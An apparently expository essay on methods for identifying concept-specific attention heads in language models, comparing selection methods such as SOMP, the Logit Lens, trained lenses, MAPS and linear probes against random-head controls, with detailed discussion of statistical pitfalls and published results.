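Even a random head matched for layer and output size may be a poor comparison for a head that a method selected. SOMP favours heads whose outputs it can reconstruct from a few vocabulary tokens. Such heads might affect the model's wording in general, whatever those tokens are. This possibility can be tested with heads that the same method selects for an unrelated word list, but not with random heads.

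For country names, the researcher could run SOMP again with lists of colours, months or musical instruments, flip the top 8 heads for each list, and measure accuracy on the country questions. The lists should be about as long as the country list, since a longer list can explain more of any head's output. Each list gives only one control set, so reaching p = 0.05 would take 19 unrelated lists. A few lists are a useful check even without a p-value.

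Basile and colleagues ran something close to this on image classification. They selected heads using the class names of one dataset and flipped them while the model classified images from another. The damage was greater when the two datasets were related. Heads selected for handwritten digits also hurt the recognition of traffic signs, probably because the signs have numbers on them. The main difficulty with the control, as this example illustrates, is that a word list that looks unrelated may share content with the task.

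Some heads may appear in both selections. Removing them from the control makes the contrast between the concepts cleaner, but it also hides how many of the selected heads are the same for every list, so the researcher should report the overlap.

The claim being tested should determine which heads the control draws from. In each of three audio models, Das found 100 heads that could redirect a description to a chosen speaker. Between 66 and 74 of them also ranked in the top 100 when a text-only model did a written version of the task, and these shared heads alone produced almost all of the effect. A comparison with random heads from outside the 100 could not show whether being shared was the reason. Das therefore drew random sets of the same size from inside the 100, and they did nearly as well. On the model where the shared heads had the clearest lead, Das made only three such draws, so the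 shared heads would rank first by chance a quarter of the time.

### The control in Head Pursuit

Basile and colleagues compared the heads SOMP selected with ten random sets. Each random set had as many heads in each layer as SOMP's selection but included none of the same heads. They report the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the draws.

Ten random draws are far better than one because they show roughly how much the result depends on which heads are drawn. However, they cannot give a p-value below 0.09 for any single comparison. The interquartile range also makes the random results look less variable than they are. About half of random sets would fall outside that range, so a selected set falling outside it is only weak evidence that it differs from a random one. Plotting all ten results would show the full spread without any extra runs.

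Matching layer counts removes depth as an explanation for SOMP's advantage, but it does not control for output size. This matters because the intervention flips each head's sign, and SOMP's ranking does not depend on output size. The selected heads could have larger or smaller outputs than their neighbours, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

Excluding the selected heads from the random sets prevents them from being compared with themselves. Huang did the same in the layer-matched control. But the exclusion also biases the result slightly towards the method. Suppose a layer of 32 heads contains 4 that matter, and the method selects 4 heads there, 3 of which matter. A random set of 4 from the whole layer would include 0.5 heads that matter on average, while a set drawn from the remaining 28 would include 0.14. The bias is small when the selection takes few heads from each layer. It grows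 as the selection takes up more of a layer, and the p-value formula also becomes less accurate.

The random-head control showed that flipping 32 heads was too large an intervention for some tasks in two of the models, which testing only the selected heads would have hidden. On traffic signs, the median accuracy relative to the unaltered model was 0.41 in Gemma3-12B and 0.38 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B when 32 random heads were flipped. Flipping SOMP's heads reduced accuracy to zero in both models, but flipping random heads was enough to cause about 60 per cent of that fall. With 8 random heads, the medians were 0.95 and 0.94, so the smaller sets give a clearer test.

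In their image results, Basile and colleagues show the same random sets beside the Logit Lens. These sets match the layers of SOMP's heads, but the Logit Lens may well select heads from other layers. The sets also exclude only SOMP's heads, so the control for the Logit Lens can include heads that it ranks highly.

A made-up example shows how this could mislead. Suppose accuracy falls to 0.60 after intervening on SOMP's heads and to 0.55 after intervening on the Logit Lens's, so the Logit Lens seems to have found more important heads. Intervening on random heads from SOMP's layers leaves accuracy at 0.95, while doing the same in the Logit Lens's layers leaves it at 0.70. Compared with these controls, SOMP's heads lower accuracy by an extra 0.35 and the Logit Lens's by an extra 0.15. Both comparisons are valid, but the second requires a separate control for each method.

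Das had this problem when comparing two ways of ranking heads by attention. On one model, heads from one ranking redirected the description on 99.0 per cent of trials, and heads from the other did so on 1.7 per cent. The two sets were about seventeen layers apart, and Das acknowledges having no control to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of depth.

### Truthfulness in Alpaca-7B

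A method can beat random heads by a wide margin and still not support the conclusion people draw from it. The clearest example comes from *Inference-Time Intervention*, in which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make language models answer more truthfully without retraining them. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers.

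They first ran each question with one of its answers through the model and recorded every head's activity at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from this activity whether the answer was true. Many probes were no more accurate than guessing, which would score 50 per cent, but the best reached 83.3 per cent on held-out data. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes.

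The edit itself is simple. Let $z_h$ be the 128 numbers that a head produces before $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream. For each selected head, Li and colleagues took the average of $z_h$ over true answers minus its average over false ones, which gives a direction $\theta_h$. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced

$$z_h \;\to\; z_h + \lambda\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

at every token, where $\sigma_h$ is how much the head's activity normally varies along that direction and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model cannot do well by always declining to comment. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

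They also tested the choice of direction and the choice of heads on LLaMA-7B itself. The score was 30.5 per cent without an edit, 42.3 per cent with their edit, 31.2 per cent with random directions and 35.4 per cent when they edited every head. These results look like good evidence that truthfulness is located in a small group of heads, which is known as a localisation claim.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the procedure on Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, like the running example. They compared editing the 16 heads with the best probes to editing 16 random sets of 16 heads, computing a new direction for every head and trying a range of strengths. The heads with the best probes did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch do not name the test behind this p-value.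 Ranking one set against 16 others cannot give a p-value below 1/17, or about 0.06, so the test must have used more data points or assumed a shape for the distribution.

They then pointed out that the comparison was unfair to the random heads. Both the selection and the edit use the difference between a head's activity on true and false answers. Where a probe performs poorly, the estimated direction may be mostly noise, and an edit along it would fail even if a different edit to the same head would work. They argue that localisation depends on the best edit possible at each location.

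To approximate it, they trained the edits. For a question $x$ with a truthful answer $y^+$ and an untruthful one $y^-$, training moves

$$\log \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)/\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)/\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

towards a fixed positive target, where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after the edit. The edited model therefore comes to favour truthful answers more than the original did, but only up to a point. In each layer, the edit adds the vector

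$$(a \cdot z)\sum_{h \in S} W_{O,h}\, b_h$$

to the residual stream. Here $z$ contains the activity of all the heads in the layer, $S$ is the set of chosen heads, and training finds $a$ and the $b_h$. The $b_h$ determine what the edit writes, while $a$ determines how strongly it writes on each input.

With these edits, the 16 probed heads did about as well as training across all heads, but the same random sets that had failed earlier often did too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five worked as well as training the whole model, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

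If that proportion held across the model, about 21 per cent of heads would be good places to edit. The sample is small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 40 per cent, or roughly 95 to 415 heads. At 21 per cent, a random set of 16 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one such head, which would explain why the random sets succeeded. In the earlier calculation, where only 20 heads mattered, most random sets missed all of them. Random heads are therefore a stronger control when the intervention can work through more heads.

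### What this refutes, and how defenders of localisation can reply

The experiment is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the inference that if editing certain heads produces a behaviour, the behaviour resides in those heads. Wang and Veitch argue that this applies to any behaviour and any method of selecting heads. The experiment also shows that a tiny p-value against random heads does not justify the inference, because the result may depend on how well the edit suits the selected heads.

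The experiment does not rule out that a small group of heads has a special role in truthfulness. The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, not by what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", though they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence either. The experiment covers only one concept in one model, so it is unclear how often optimised edits would erase the difference between probed and random heads elsewhere.

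Defenders of the original claim can object that a trained edit adds something new to the model. The standard edit uses a direction already present in a head's activity, whereas the optimised edit to a single head trains 128 numbers in $b_h$ and another 4,096 in $a$, using 6,560 pairs of answers. Its success may show only that the head offers a usable route into the residual stream. Wang and Veitch also restrict $b$ to the chosen heads but not $a$, so the strength of an edit "at one head" can depend on the activity of all 32 heads in its layer. This is a serious objection to treating the five single heads as five places where truthfulness is located. It does less to help the original claim, because the success of an edit at the probed heads is open to the same doubt.

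In its weakest sense, localisation means only that an edit at a given location can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires a much stronger sense, in which the behaviour cannot bypass those heads. Wang and Veitch accept that there may be useful senses in between, but as they see it, all of them would require the location to be better than a random one.

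It is better to test whether the model needs the heads in normal operation. Kadir and Sonntag tested the same heads both ways. One of their selected sets redirected the model no better than random heads did, scoring 0.148 against 0.147. But when they stopped those selected heads from attending to the image, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.126 more than it did on irrelevant images. The same measure averaged about zero for 250 layer-matched random sets and reached at most 0.025 for sets built to cause general damage. A model can therefore rely on particular heads even when intervening on them redirects it no better than intervening on random ones. A pilot with weaker steering also suggested that some selected sets do redirect the model better than random sets, so very strong interventions may hide real differences between heads.

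Selected heads can beat random ones on a task without being specific to that task. Huang's five heads beat all 1,000 random sets on the word-sequence task, but removing them also affected simple arithmetic. The difference between the two effects was 0.139 for the selected heads and averaged 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). In a larger run, planned in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the difference was significantly larger for the selected heads than for random ones (p = 0.001).

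## The Logit Lens and other vocabulary-based baselines

Random heads carry no information about country names, so a fair comparison should also include a simple baseline that uses the same word list. The Logit Lens is the obvious choice for methods that describe heads with tokens, since it needs no training and only one matrix multiplication per head.

### Reading one head

The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced the Logit Lens in 2020 to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The usual method, as described in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), applies the model's final normalisation to the residual stream after some layer, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and uses softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. At the last layer, this reproduces the model's output exactly.

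We can apply the logit lens to a single head by replacing the residual stream with the head's output $h$. The product $W_U h$ then gives the head's direct contribution to each token's logit.

A comparison should state whether it normalises $h$ by dividing it by its own length. Normalisation leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, so it hardly matters for describing a head. But it strongly affects how heads are ranked, because a head that writes almost nothing then gets logits as large as those of a head that writes a lot.

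The comparison also needs a rule for words that the tokenizer splits. *Semantic Gravity Wells* uses a word's first token. This can be misleading for country names. If the tokenizer splits "Switzerland" after "Sw", a head that writes "Sw" as the start of "Sweden" or "Sweet" gets the same credit.

### From one prompt to a ranking

The Logit Lens reads one vector at a time, so a researcher has to decide how to combine many prompts. To describe heads, Basile and colleagues stored the five highest-scoring tokens for each prompt and kept the five that occurred most often overall. For the head they labelled "Months", this gave Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October and February, which is a noisier list than the five months SOMP returned. (Such lists also tend to contain near-duplicates, like Oct and October.)

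To rank heads, they averaged the logits of the concept's tokens. With $n$ prompts, a set $C$ of country tokens and unembedding rows $u_c$, the score without normalisation is

$$\frac{1}{n|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c \in C} u_c^\top h_i \;=\; \bar u_C^\top\, \bar h ,$$

where $\bar u_C$ is the average country row and $\bar h$ is the head's average output. However many prompts and countries there are, the ranking depends only on how far each head's average output points along one direction.

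This makes the baseline weaker than it needs to be. A head that raises "France" on some prompts and lowers it equally on others scores zero, although it clearly has something to do with France. The score is high for a head that raises every token's logit by the same amount, although this changes no prediction. The score also grows with the size of the output, so the ranking favours heads with large outputs, and flipping those heads may do more damage whatever their outputs contain.

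Two of these problems can be fixed with little computation. Subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary removes the part that raises every token's logit, and dividing by the length of the head's output vector removes the advantage of heads with large outputs. Basile and colleagues don't describe either correction. Anyone who wants to claim an advantage over the Logit Lens should try both.

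### SOMP step by step

SOMP starts from a matrix $H$, whose rows are the head's outputs on each prompt, and a dictionary $D$, whose rows are the unembedding rows. It tries to rebuild all the rows of $H$ at once from a few rows of $D$. Nothing has been rebuilt at the start, so the remainder is $R^0 = H$. Each step then does the following.

1. Score every token $j$ by the total size of its dot products with the remainder, and pick the highest:
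$$p^t = \arg\max_j \left\lVert D[j]\,(R^t)^\top \right\rVert_1 .$$
2. Add that token to the set $S$ of tokens picked so far.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the picked tokens by least squares:
$$W^t = \arg\min_W \left\lVert H - W D[S] \right\rVert_F .$$
4. Subtract the new reconstruction to get the next remainder, $R^{t+1} = H - W^t D[S]$.

The tokens picked in this way describe the head. For the ranking by explained variance, $D$ contains only the concept's tokens.

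In a made-up three-dimensional residual stream, the row for "France" is (1, 0, 0), the row for "French" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the row for "Japan" is (0, 0, 1). A head writes (2, 0, 1) on one prompt and (−2, 0, 1) on another. The absolute logits add up to 4 for "France", 3.2 for "French" and 2 for "Japan", so SOMP picks "France" first and fits it with coefficients of 2 and −2. This leaves (0, 0, 1) on both prompts, which is orthogonal to the row for "French", so "French" now scores zero. SOMP picks "Japan" next, which completes the reconstruction. The mean logits are 0 for "France" and "French" and 1 for "Japan", so the Logit Lens would return only "Japan", although "France" accounts for 8 of the 10 units of squared length in the head's output.

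With a single prompt and a single step, the score in step 1 becomes $|u_j^\top h|$, the absolute value of the token's logit under the Logit Lens. Basile and colleagues therefore describe the Logit Lens as one step of matching pursuit on one example, which makes it the natural baseline for their method. The two can still pick different tokens, because the Logit Lens ranks tokens by signed logit and SOMP ranks them by absolute value. For the output (−2, 0, 1), the Logit Lens ranks "Japan" first, while SOMP picks "France" with a negative coefficient. SOMP can therefore select heads that suppress a concept as well as heads that promote it.

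Anyone reimplementing the method should also check the length of the dictionary rows. Matching pursuit normally scales them to length one, but the paper's formulas omit this step. Without it, tokens with longer rows are more likely to be selected.

### How SOMP compares with the Logit Lens

Basile and colleagues compared heads selected by SOMP, heads selected by the Logit Lens and random heads on four kinds of task. On trivia questions, they flipped the sign of the chosen heads in Mistral-7B and measured F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. Flipping SOMP's heads lowered F1 more on questions whose answer was a country than on other questions. Flipping the Logit Lens's heads lowered it equally on both, and flipping random heads had little effect on either.

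They conclude that the Logit Lens finds heads that matter for answering questions but are not specific to countries. This is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of method matters, because a test on country questions alone would have made the heads' general effect look specific to countries. The result would also be expected if the Logit Lens simply favoured heads with large outputs. The experiment doesn't separate that explanation from a real advantage of decomposing the output into several tokens.

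For toxic language, they used a classifier to count toxic responses relative to the unaltered model, so lower numbers are better. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, which collects text from the web, and from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, whose prompts are designed to provoke harmful answers.

| Prompts | Heads flipped | SOMP | Logit Lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
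| Web text | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Web text | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Engineered | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Engineered | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Engineered | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The Logit Lens does slightly better than SOMP in one row, with 8 heads on the engineered prompts. On toxic words withheld from the selection list, the Logit Lens and SOMP are level with 8 heads on web text (0.99 against 1.00), but neither had any real effect there. On the engineered prompts, SOMP's 8 heads reduced the withheld words to 0.80 and the Logit Lens's to 0.89. Most of the gaps in the table are modest, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

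The numbers are LLaVA-NeXT-7B's image classification accuracies relative to the unaltered model, and a lower number means the heads mattered more. The last column, which is not in the paper, averages the results across the six datasets.

| Heads flipped | Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Satellite images | Aerial scenes | Textures | Traffic signs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
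| 8 | SOMP | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 8 | Logit Lens | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 8 | Random | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 16 | SOMP | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 16 | Logit Lens | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 16 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 32 | SOMP | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
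| 32 | Logit Lens | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 32 | Random | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

With 32 heads, SOMP leads random heads by 0.62 but the Logit Lens by only 0.14. The Logit Lens, which takes one matrix multiplication, achieves 78 per cent of the extra damage that SOMP does compared with random heads. A paper that reported only the random control would make SOMP's contribution look much larger.

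From 8 to 32 heads, SOMP's lead over random heads rises from 0.28 to 0.62, while its lead over the Logit Lens falls from 0.19 to 0.14. SOMP therefore seems most useful for picking the first few heads. Textures and satellite images account for about 80 per cent of its lead over the Logit Lens at 32 heads, and without textures the average lead would be 0.08. The Logit Lens does better in just one of the 18 comparisons (textures with 8 heads), but the two methods are within 0.02 of each other in several others.

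The results for captioning are very different. LLaVA-NeXT-7B described photographs, and Basile and colleagues counted the words for colours, sentiments or quantities in its captions. They tried to suppress these words by flipping the selected heads and to promote them by multiplying the heads' outputs by 5. A count of 1 means no change.

| Words | Heads | Suppress: SOMP | Suppress: Logit Lens | Suppress: random | Promote: SOMP | Promote: Logit Lens | Promote: random |
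|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Colours | 16 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Colours | 32 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.21 | 2.44 | 1.19 | 0.96 |
| Sentiments | 8 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 4.13 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Sentiments | 16 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 4.97 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| Sentiments | 32 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 4.57 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Quantities | 8 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
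| Quantities | 16 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Quantities | 32 | 0.09 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.61 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

SOMP wins every comparison in this table, most of them by a wide margin. But the Logit Lens did about as badly as random heads at suppressing sentiments and quantities, so beating it there shows little more than beating random heads would. The Logit Lens is a strong baseline for classification and a very weak one for most of the captioning tests. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and it would be worth knowing whether the corrected versions of the score close the gap.

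The Logit Lens sometimes scores higher than SOMP on CIDEr, which measures how well a caption matches captions written by people. With 32 heads flipped to suppress quantities, relative CIDEr was 0.94 for the Logit Lens and 0.81 for SOMP. This is weak evidence for the Logit Lens, because an intervention that fails to remove anything also preserves the caption. Promotion is a better test of side effects. It reduced relative CIDEr to 0.54 with the Logit Lens's 32 quantity heads and to 0.90 with SOMP's.

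Basile and colleagues compared SOMP with the Logit Lens only on Mistral-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which is built on Mistral-7B. They also tested LLaVA-NeXT-13B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but on those models they compared SOMP only with random heads.

Basile and colleagues don't compare SOMP with linear probes, although the paper's subtitle contains the word "probing". They use the word to mean reading activations with the model's own output layer, and they train no classifier on labelled examples. They also don't compare SOMP with a ranking based on ablating heads one at a time. Their results therefore show that SOMP usually beats one simple way of using a word list, but not that it beats methods with access to labels or causal effects.

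### Why the lens fails in early layers

The Logit Lens assumes that a concept is represented along the same direction in an intermediate layer as at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a model need not work this way. Each layer can represent a concept along any direction that later layers can use, and only the last layers have to align with $W_U$.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often the lens's top token was correct over 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. It was correct 3.0 per cent of the time after the first layer, 8.6 per cent after the sixth and 22.7 per cent after the ninth. *Semantic Gravity Wells* found that the target word's probability stayed near zero through the first 22 layers of a 28-layer model. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model has not yet selected a word, but the probability would also be near zero if the model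 had selected the word and stored it in a form that the lens cannot decode.

Ranking heads by the Logit Lens tends to favour late heads over early ones. SOMP has the same bias because its dictionary is made of the same unembedding rows. Its lead over the Logit Lens is therefore not evidence that it finds early heads, which both methods may miss.

### Lenses that researchers train

The Tuned Lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to correct the mismatch by mapping the residual stream $x$ to $A_\ell x + b_\ell$ before applying the unembedding matrix. $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are trained separately for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the Tuned Lens showed that factual information often emerges earlier than the plain lens suggests. In *Darkness Visible*, it raised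 the early readings by about 6 percentage points, from 3.0 to 9.0 per cent after the first layer, but most early predictions were still wrong.

Training a lens towards the model's final prediction can also hide intermediate steps. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of the country where sushi comes from, and an intermediate layer represents "Japan". A lens trained to predict the final answer may show "Tokyo" instead. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports the objection that the Tuned Lens tends to skip unspoken intermediate steps and show the answer. A head that writes country names could then be mistaken for one that writes capitals.

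The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoids this training objective. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix $J_\ell$, which gives the average effect, over many prompts, of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final residual stream at the same and later positions. The Logit Lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. According to *U-Space* (2026), fitting the Jacobian lens requires only unlabelled prompts and backpropagation through the frozen model.

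*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that the rows of $W_U J_\ell$ give one direction per token for each layer. Using these rows in place of the unembedding rows in both the Logit Lens and SOMP would give the two methods the same correction for depth. If SOMP still did better, its lead would be harder to attribute to the particular way the plain lens fails.

#### One lens per head

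While the Tuned Lens applies to whole layers, *Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate lens for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, also to match the model's final prediction. Each lens has about 38 million parameters, for a total of 5.5 billion, many times more than the model has. Training took about 1,200 GPU hours for each layer's 12 lenses, or roughly 14,400 hours in total.

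They found the resulting token lists richer than those from the unembedding matrix, but left quantitative evaluation to future work. One of their examples shows that it is easy to read too much into such lists. On a prompt about the first Black president, the list for head 8 of layer 9 included "Negro" and "Confederacy", and they suggested investigating the head as a source of racial bias. On a prompt containing an instruction to print "Nazi", the same head's list included "Holocaust", "Reich" and "Berlin". On a grammar question, the list was mostly punctuation and common words. The head may simply write words associated with the prompt's topic.

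Basile and colleagues mention Attention Lens but leave it out of their experiments because, they say, training a lens for every head takes too much compute for models with billions of parameters. That reason was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker now, because Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) present HeadLens, a method that needs much less compute, in *Counting Circuits*.

HeadLens trains one translation per layer on the combined output of all the layer's heads. To read a single head, it applies that translation to the head's output alone:

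$$W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

Che and colleagues compared HeadLens with Attention Lens on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 784 heads, using 2,000 images of one to ten polygons. HeadLens needed 28 lenses and 38 seconds of training, while Attention Lens needed 784 lenses and about 40 minutes on the same hardware.

They also argue that Attention Lens makes too many heads look important. In activation patching, only 43 of the 784 heads mattered much for counting. Yet the top token from Attention Lens matched the model's final answer 40.5 per cent of the time on average across all heads, compared with 15.7 per cent for HeadLens. Each Attention Lens can find anything in a head's output that helps predict the answer, whether or not the model uses it. Their other measure, the best head's score divided by the average score, was 5.8 for HeadLens and 2.8 for Attention Lens.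 It supports the same conclusion less directly, because the score counts words for colours and shapes instead of numbers. Both methods still identified the same three heads in layer 26 as central to counting.

The comparison does not include the plain Logit Lens applied to heads, so it doesn't show whether training a lens helps. Che and colleagues also used their own smaller version of Attention Lens, which reads the 128 numbers a head produces before $W_O$. They criticise Attention Lens for bypassing $W_O$, but the original takes a vector as wide as the residual stream. The difference probably matters little for their main argument, since a freely trained linear map can usually extract the same information from either vector. However, the original lens would use more resources than their figures show.

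HeadLens may have its own weakness in the term $b_\ell$. If a head writes almost nothing, $A_\ell h$ is close to zero and the lens decodes $b_\ell$ instead, which normalisation then scales up to full strength. Because the training images all called for a number, $b_\ell$ may decode to numbers. A researcher can check for this by decoding a vector of zeros and discounting any head whose output decodes to a similar list.

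Even a trained lens can miss heads that matter. Che and colleagues list the 20 heads with the largest effects in activation patching. For the third head on the list (layer 26, head 25), HeadLens's top ten tokens included the correct number on 92 per cent of images. For the fourth and fifth, in layers 18 and 16, they included it on 13 and 10 per cent. A list that always contained the same single number would score 10 per cent if all ten counts were equally common. A ranking based on vocabulary would therefore drop two of the top five heads. Both attend almost entirely to the image and may pass on information in a form that isn't yet a number word.

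It is fair to include trained lenses when the comparison covers earlier layers and the researcher counts their training data and computing time as part of the budget. The training prompts must be separate from the test prompts, as for any fitted method. For finding the few heads that specialise in a concept, HeadLens is the better choice of the two, with the plain Logit Lens run alongside it.

### Reading function from the weights

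The results of all these methods depend on the text that the model processes. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, by Elhelo and Geva, presents a method called MAPS that uses only the weights. For every pair of tokens $s$ and $y$, it computes

$$M_{s,y} = u_y^\top W_O W_V e_s ,$$

where $e_s$ is the vector that the model assigns to token $s$ at the start, before any layer has acted. A head that attends only to $s$, and finds the residual stream there unchanged, writes $W_O W_V e_s$. Row $s$ of $M$ is therefore what the Logit Lens would show for that head, and MAPS amounts to applying the lens to every possible input token at once.

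To test for a relation such as country to capital, MAPS takes a list of pairs like France and Paris. The head's score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens in the first token's row. Elhelo and Geva mostly used $k = 10$, or 25 for Llama-3.1 models, which have larger vocabularies. They counted a head as implementing a relation if its score reached 15 per cent. For heads that suppress an answer, they reversed the sign of the row.

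Elhelo and Geva checked the scores against the heads' outputs when the model runs on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for country to capital, but only 0.36 for a word's last letter and 0.45 for the location of a work. The high correlations are encouraging, but they don't validate the vocabulary reading, because Elhelo and Geva also used the unembedding matrix to read the outputs.

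Ablation is a more independent test. As in GPT-2 XL, removing the country-to-capital heads from Pythia-12B cut accuracy on that task to zero, while accuracy on unrelated tasks barely changed (0.89 before, 0.90 after). The heads that form comparatives, such as "faster" from "fast", were less specific, since removing them lowered accuracy from 0.91 to 0.20 on their own task and from 0.92 to 0.63 on the others. These experiments included random heads and control tasks for comparison but no other selection method, so it is unclear how much better MAPS is than a Logit Lens ranking on the same prompts.

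MAPS can find heads that a study of one task would overlook. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered the known heads that copy names or suppress copying them, and identified 25 more with similar operations. Some of these may be inactive in the John-and-Mary task but active in others. This breadth is a disadvantage in a comparison on a single task, because MAPS ignores the QK circuit and can therefore include heads that have suitable weights but never attend to the relevant token.

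MAPS is a fair competitor when the concept is a relation between single tokens. Country names are not a relation, so a researcher would have to choose one, such as nationality to country, and that choice gives MAPS information that SOMP doesn't receive. The researcher could instead use only the word list, by taking the tokens in the test questions and counting how often any country appears among the top $k$ entries in their rows.

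MAPS is more limited in the early and last layers. Early heads may write in directions that the unembedding matrix can't decode, and late heads read from a residual stream that many layers have already changed, so $e_s$ poorly approximates their input. When Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to look for patterns in the strongest entries of $M$ for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, it found one for 60 to 96 per cent of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers.

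## Linear probes and direct causal rankings as baselines

The Logit Lens needs only a word list to rank heads. A researcher who can also label examples can rank them by training a linear probe for each head, and one who can intervene on the model can directly measure how much each head matters to the answer.

### Probing every head

For country names, the probing baseline has four steps.

1. Collect questions and label them, with $y = 1$ if the answer is a country and $y = 0$ if it is something else. Split them into a training set and a validation set.
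2. Run the model once on each question. At the last token, store the 128 numbers $z$ that each head produces before $W_O$.
3. For each head, fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ on the training set by minimising
$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w^\top z_i + b),$$
where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\lambda$ penalises large weights.
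4. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on the validation set.

The penalty keeps a probe from fitting noise when examples are few. The researcher should choose $\lambda$ within the training set, by the same rule for every head.

Li and colleagues used this procedure to find their truthfulness heads, training on four fifths of 5,918 question-answer pairs. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) still scores heads in much the same way, with one linear probe per head at the final token of the answer.

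Some details of the procedure can distort the ranking. Li and colleagues give 50 per cent as the accuracy of random guessing, but their questions have on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers, so a probe that always predicted "false" would be right about 56 per cent of the time. They also split the pairs at random, which can put answers to the same question on both sides of the split, so it is safer to keep each question's answers together.

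The size of the validation set matters because the ranking picks the best of many scores. With 100 balanced validation examples, the accuracy of a probe on a useless head has a standard error of 0.05, and the best of 1,024 useless heads would score about 0.66 by luck if their errors were independent. With about 1,180 examples, as in Li and colleagues' split, the best would score about 0.55.

The top heads may also carry the same information. When Li and colleagues trained a single probe on all the heads, it reached 84.4 per cent accuracy, only 1.1 points more than a probe on the best head alone.

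### Why a decodable property may go unused

A probe shows that a head's output contains information about a property, but not that the rest of the model uses it. Suppose an early MLP adds a signal to the residual stream whenever a question is about a country. Every later head reads from that stream, so hundreds of heads may pass on a trace of the signal, and a probe on any of them could do well because it can scale up a weak trace. The trace affects the answer only if it is strong enough and later layers read the direction it lies in.

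A probe can also miss a head that the model relies on. If a head writes "a country name comes next" equally strongly on every question in the dataset, a probe can't use that signal to tell the classes apart, even though the model's answers may depend on it.

Li and colleagues report that probes were 40 percentage points more accurate at judging answers than LLaMA-7B was at answering the questions itself. This gap is suggestive, but judging an answer is easier than writing one, and guessing gets about half of the judgements right.

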